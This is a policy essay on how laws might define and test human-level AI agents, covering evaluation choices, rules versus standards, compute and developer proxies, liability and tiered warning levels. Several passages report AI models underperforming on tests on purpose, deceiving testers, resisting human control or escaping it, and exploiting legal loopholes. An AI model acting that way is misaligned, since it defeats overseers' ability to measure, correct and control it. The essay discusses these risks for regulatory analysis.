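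### Tests that depend on the tester

Plenty of evidence supports the premise about analysts' choices. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR scored rule-breaking. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why results for general-purpose models are so prone to depend on such choices. A system that only scores loan applications has an obvious target, a limited range of inputs, and results that other testers can reproduce. A general-purpose model has no single target, and it can behave very differently after further training or with a different prompt.

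A regulator could deal with much of this by fixing the tasks, scaffold, budget and scoring method in advance. Different testers would then get similar results, but those results would apply only to that set-up, and a customer might use a much better scaffold. Developers would also know what to prepare for. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes how people who know the metric begin to optimise for it and lose sight of its purpose. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran more cleanly during official emissions tests than on the road.

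Proving that an agent is reliable takes many more runs than proving that it isn't, so the premise about the difficulty of proof is only half right. Proving a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. But an agent with a 1% failure rate would fail three or more of its first 20 runs only about once in 1,000 such tests, so three failures in 20 runs are strong evidence that an agent's failure rate is above 1%.

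Different laws give companies opposite incentives. A company that wants to sell a self-driving car has to pay for expensive proof that the car is good enough. To escape a ban on human-level agents, a developer would instead have to show that its agent is not good enough, and a few failures might be enough to do that. It could produce them without falsifying anything, by using a poor scaffold or a small budget. The model might also perform below its ability during a test.

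For a law that restricts strong agents, the ability to influence results is probably the most serious of the six problems, because better statistics wouldn't solve it. To solve it, the regulator would need access to the model, a scaffold of its own, and enough skill to get the model's best performance.

Even then, a test of ability may not show what an agent tends to do. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and resist human control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable agents. CHAI, a research centre for safe AI, explains in its summary, *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), that testers need to know whether a system would try to escape human control but can't safely give it the chance.

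### One agent and two honest regulators

Suppose a law requires a licence for any agent that "can work alone for long periods about as well as a competent person on most office tasks". Suppose also that an agent is strong on long tasks, middling on reliability and weak in unfamiliar fields. Testers give it 200 tasks that would each take a person about a week, and it attempts each task five times. Of these tasks, 120 are in programming and accounting, for which its developer trained it thoroughly. The other 80 come from eight fields in which it had little training.

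| | Programming and accounting (120 tasks) | Eight other fields (80 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate | 80% | 30% |
| Tasks on which the agent succeeds all five times | 55% | 10% |
| Average success rate of a competent newcomer | 70% | 70% |
| Average success rate of an established employee | 90% | 90% |

One regulator decides that the agent needs a licence, reasoning that a week is a long time to work alone and that a freelancer who is new to a company can still be competent. The agent does better than the newcomer in the two fields that contain 120 of the 200 tasks, and the regulator counts that 60% as "most".

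The other regulator decides that it doesn't. A company that bought this agent would be replacing an established employee, and the agent does worse than that employee in all ten fields. This regulator also counts fields rather than tasks, because the large number of programming and accounting tasks reflects only what the testers chose to include. Finally, an agent that succeeds every time on only 55% of its best tasks can't work "alone", since somebody would have to check everything it did.

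Neither regulator has made a mistake or ignored evidence. Running the tests another thousand times would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't change either verdict. If the first regulator had changed just one of its choices, by counting fields or by using the established employee, the agent would have been below the threshold.

The regulators' underlying disagreement is about what the law is for. If legislators were worried about what a criminal could do with the agent, the first reading makes more sense, because a criminal can discard the failures and use the successes. If they wanted to know when companies could replace staff, the second is better. For this sort of reason, *The governance misspecification problem* recommends that laws state their purpose, although it acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well such statements work.

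### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which specify what to do, and standards, which describe a goal and leave the details to judgement. "Speed limit 55" is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard. The speed limit is easier to obey and enforce, even though driving at 60 is sometimes safe and driving at 50 is sometimes dangerous.

Vague standards can work well. American competition law grew out of a statute that makes contracts "in restraint of trade" illegal, and violating it can be a crime. Doctors and drivers must take reasonable care, although no statute lists everything this involves. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), tsvibt, who isn't a lawyer, asks whether a fuzzy definition of AGI would be any worse. Courts already decide whether a killer intended to kill, even though nobody can observe an intention directly.

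The choice between rules and standards depends partly on cost. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes the legal scholar Louis Kaplow's conclusion that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Suppose a detailed rule about agents costs $10 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each system, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $500,000 to apply to each system, mostly for experts and lawyers. The rule is cheaper overall if it is applied to at least 19 systems. If developers release 30 such systems a year, the rule has to stay useful for a little over seven months to cost less than the standard.

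A rule about fast-moving technology may not last long. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as computers capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. It had to keep raising the limit, which by the end of 2000 had reached 85,000 million, 436 times the original. By then, anyone could exceed the limit by linking ordinary computers together, but the government didn't replace this measure of performance until 2006.

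Schuett and colleagues make the strongest case for starting with words. They recommend that lawmakers start with broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and make most of them more specific over time. Regulators don't yet know which safety measures work best, and developers are better placed to find out. A principle also needs rewriting less often than a rule, and it is harder to satisfy the letter of a principle while ignoring its aim. They accept that principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce. Their approach assumes that regulators will oversee developers closely and build up expertise quickly, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. If these assumptions are wrong, they think more detailed rules might be better.

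This is a good argument for vague duties but a weaker one for vague thresholds. A company that doesn't know exactly what "safe and secure" requires can ask the regulator, record its reasons and do more than the minimum. But if it doesn't know whether its agent matches a person, it may not know that the law applies to it at all. Britain's standard for self-driving vehicles avoids this problem because a company applies for authorisation, so it already knows that it must meet the standard.

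The legal case for precise definitions also rests on how much harm a mistake could do. Unlike a wrong verdict in a murder trial, a mistake about an extremely dangerous AI system might destroy society. If the only penalty is a fine, companies may treat it as a business expense and pay lawyers to work out how close they can get to the banned system without meeting the definition, as they do with tax. A law also can't define the banned system by its final result, such as human extinction, because nobody could apply the definition in time. Nuclear controls instead focus on measurable precursors. For example, inspectors treat 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity. The equivalents for AI might be a system's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or systematically deceive people.

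The point about acting early is convincing, but the comparison with plutonium is less so. Two inspectors with good scales will agree on the weight of a piece of metal, whereas "systematically deceive" raises most of the same measurement problems as "match a person". Precise wording can also create loopholes. A 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but its wording didn't cover a Soviet missile that came down before completing an orbit. The essay *can we rely on law* warns that the leading AI models are exceptionally good at finding legal loopholes, while the legal system is slow to close them.

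### Expert panels and presumptions

An expert body could look at an agent's whole profile and decide, before release, whether the law applies. The developer would then have its advance notice, and other companies would gradually learn from published decisions where the line was. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments should build institutions that can produce and apply rules, in addition to writing rules. One proposal is a register of frontier models and autonomous agents, which would let a regulator see which systems exist without comparing them with people.

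But experts can't find an answer in the law if it doesn't contain one. If the two regulators from the licence example sat on a panel with a third, the third would decide the verdict, and someone else in that seat might have decided differently. A cautious panel would require licences for many harmless agents, and one that relied on the developer's own tests would miss some dangerous ones. Decisions also take time, and at the current rate the leading agents' horizons would more than double during a four-month review.

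Another remedy is to presume that the law applies unless the developer proves otherwise, as the EU does for models above its compute threshold. The developer, which knows the most about the system, then has to supply the evidence, but it also has a reason to make the system look weak.

Suppose there are 100 new systems, of which ten are dangerous enough to need regulation. A compute threshold covers 40 systems, including eight of the ten. If the threshold is final, 32 harmless systems are regulated and two dangerous ones are missed. If developers can challenge it, perhaps 24 of the 32 harmless systems are exempted, but so are two of the eight dangerous ones, because they did badly on the tests. Allowing challenges is therefore worthwhile only if missing a dangerous system is less than 12 times as bad as regulating a harmless one. For a risk of catastrophe, it probably isn't worthwhile unless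 the regulator runs the tests itself.

### Avoiding the comparison

Cohen and colleagues propose that developers be barred from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. These controls apply before an agent exists, so they don't rely on testing a finished agent that might deceive the tester. Officials would still need to decide what "sufficiently capable" means, but they could do this when setting the resource limit, without judging every system separately.

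The main drawback of a resource limit is that the link between resources and ability keeps changing. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5, according to *The governance misspecification problem*. A spending limit that was right for that ability in 2017 would have been 200 times too high four years later. Unless officials keep lowering the limit, increasingly capable systems fall below it. It can also cover harmless systems, such as a large climate model. *Position* (2025) adds that a threshold based on training compute misses agents whose ability comes from computation they use while working, and proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own.

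Companies may also change their methods to avoid a proxy. Wang, Selbst and colleagues describe how, when the EU regulated crops made with one kind of genetic engineering, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. Wang and colleagues would therefore use technical proxies only if regulating particular uses is impractical, the technology itself creates a severe and plausible risk, and the benefits of the proxy outweigh its harms.

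In most cases, they would rather regulate what people use AI for. This would work well for the bookkeeping agent, because a rule for agents that close company accounts could specify the tasks, the acceptable error rate and the qualifications of the human bookkeepers. It would work badly for an agent whose danger came from combining ordinary skills from many fields. The conditions for using a proxy are therefore most likely to hold for catastrophic risks.

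Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers rather than particular models or uses, which makes the developer's size a different proxy. A company can easily tell whether it counts as large if the law sets a spending or revenue figure. The false alarms would be large companies' harmless products, and the missed cases would include a small company that turned someone else's open-weight model into a dangerous agent.

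Liability law could postpone the comparison until something goes wrong. Keep the Future Human proposes that developers of highly general, capable and autonomous systems pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. Less demanding rules would apply to models below a compute threshold and to AI that is roughly below human expert level at its tasks. A court would then judge a specific system after an actual accident, which is easier than judging an agent's abilities in general. But compensation comes too late for irreversible damage, and a developer that isn't sure which rules apply may have trouble buying insurance.

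### Several lower warning levels

A law could also set several levels instead of one, starting with light duties well below the point of concern. METR (2024) explains that a good continuous measure of autonomy would let developers describe a safety buffer and forecast when they will need stronger protections. Suppose the strictest duties begin at a horizon of 160 hours and a duty to report begins at 40 hours. These levels are two doublings apart, so at the current rate a regulator would have about seven months' notice. If the measured horizon were too low by a factor of 2.3, the warning would come about four months late, leaving less than three months. With the same error, a reporting level of 20 hours would leave more than six months.

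Lower levels produce more false alarms, but a false alarm matters much less if it only leads to a report or an extra test. Missed cases are harder to prevent. A new model might jump past several levels at once, and an agent with a short horizon might be dangerous for other reasons, such as its skill at manipulating people. A regulator would therefore need levels for more than one property. Developers could still dispute each level, though they would have less reason to pay lawyers to fight a reporting duty than a ban.

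In the licence example, both regulators would agree that the agent had passed a 40-hour warning level in programming and accounting, because it completed 80% of the week-long tasks in those fields. The developer would have to report the agent and let the regulator test it. The two regulators could keep disagreeing about whether the agent matched a competent person while they collected better evidence.
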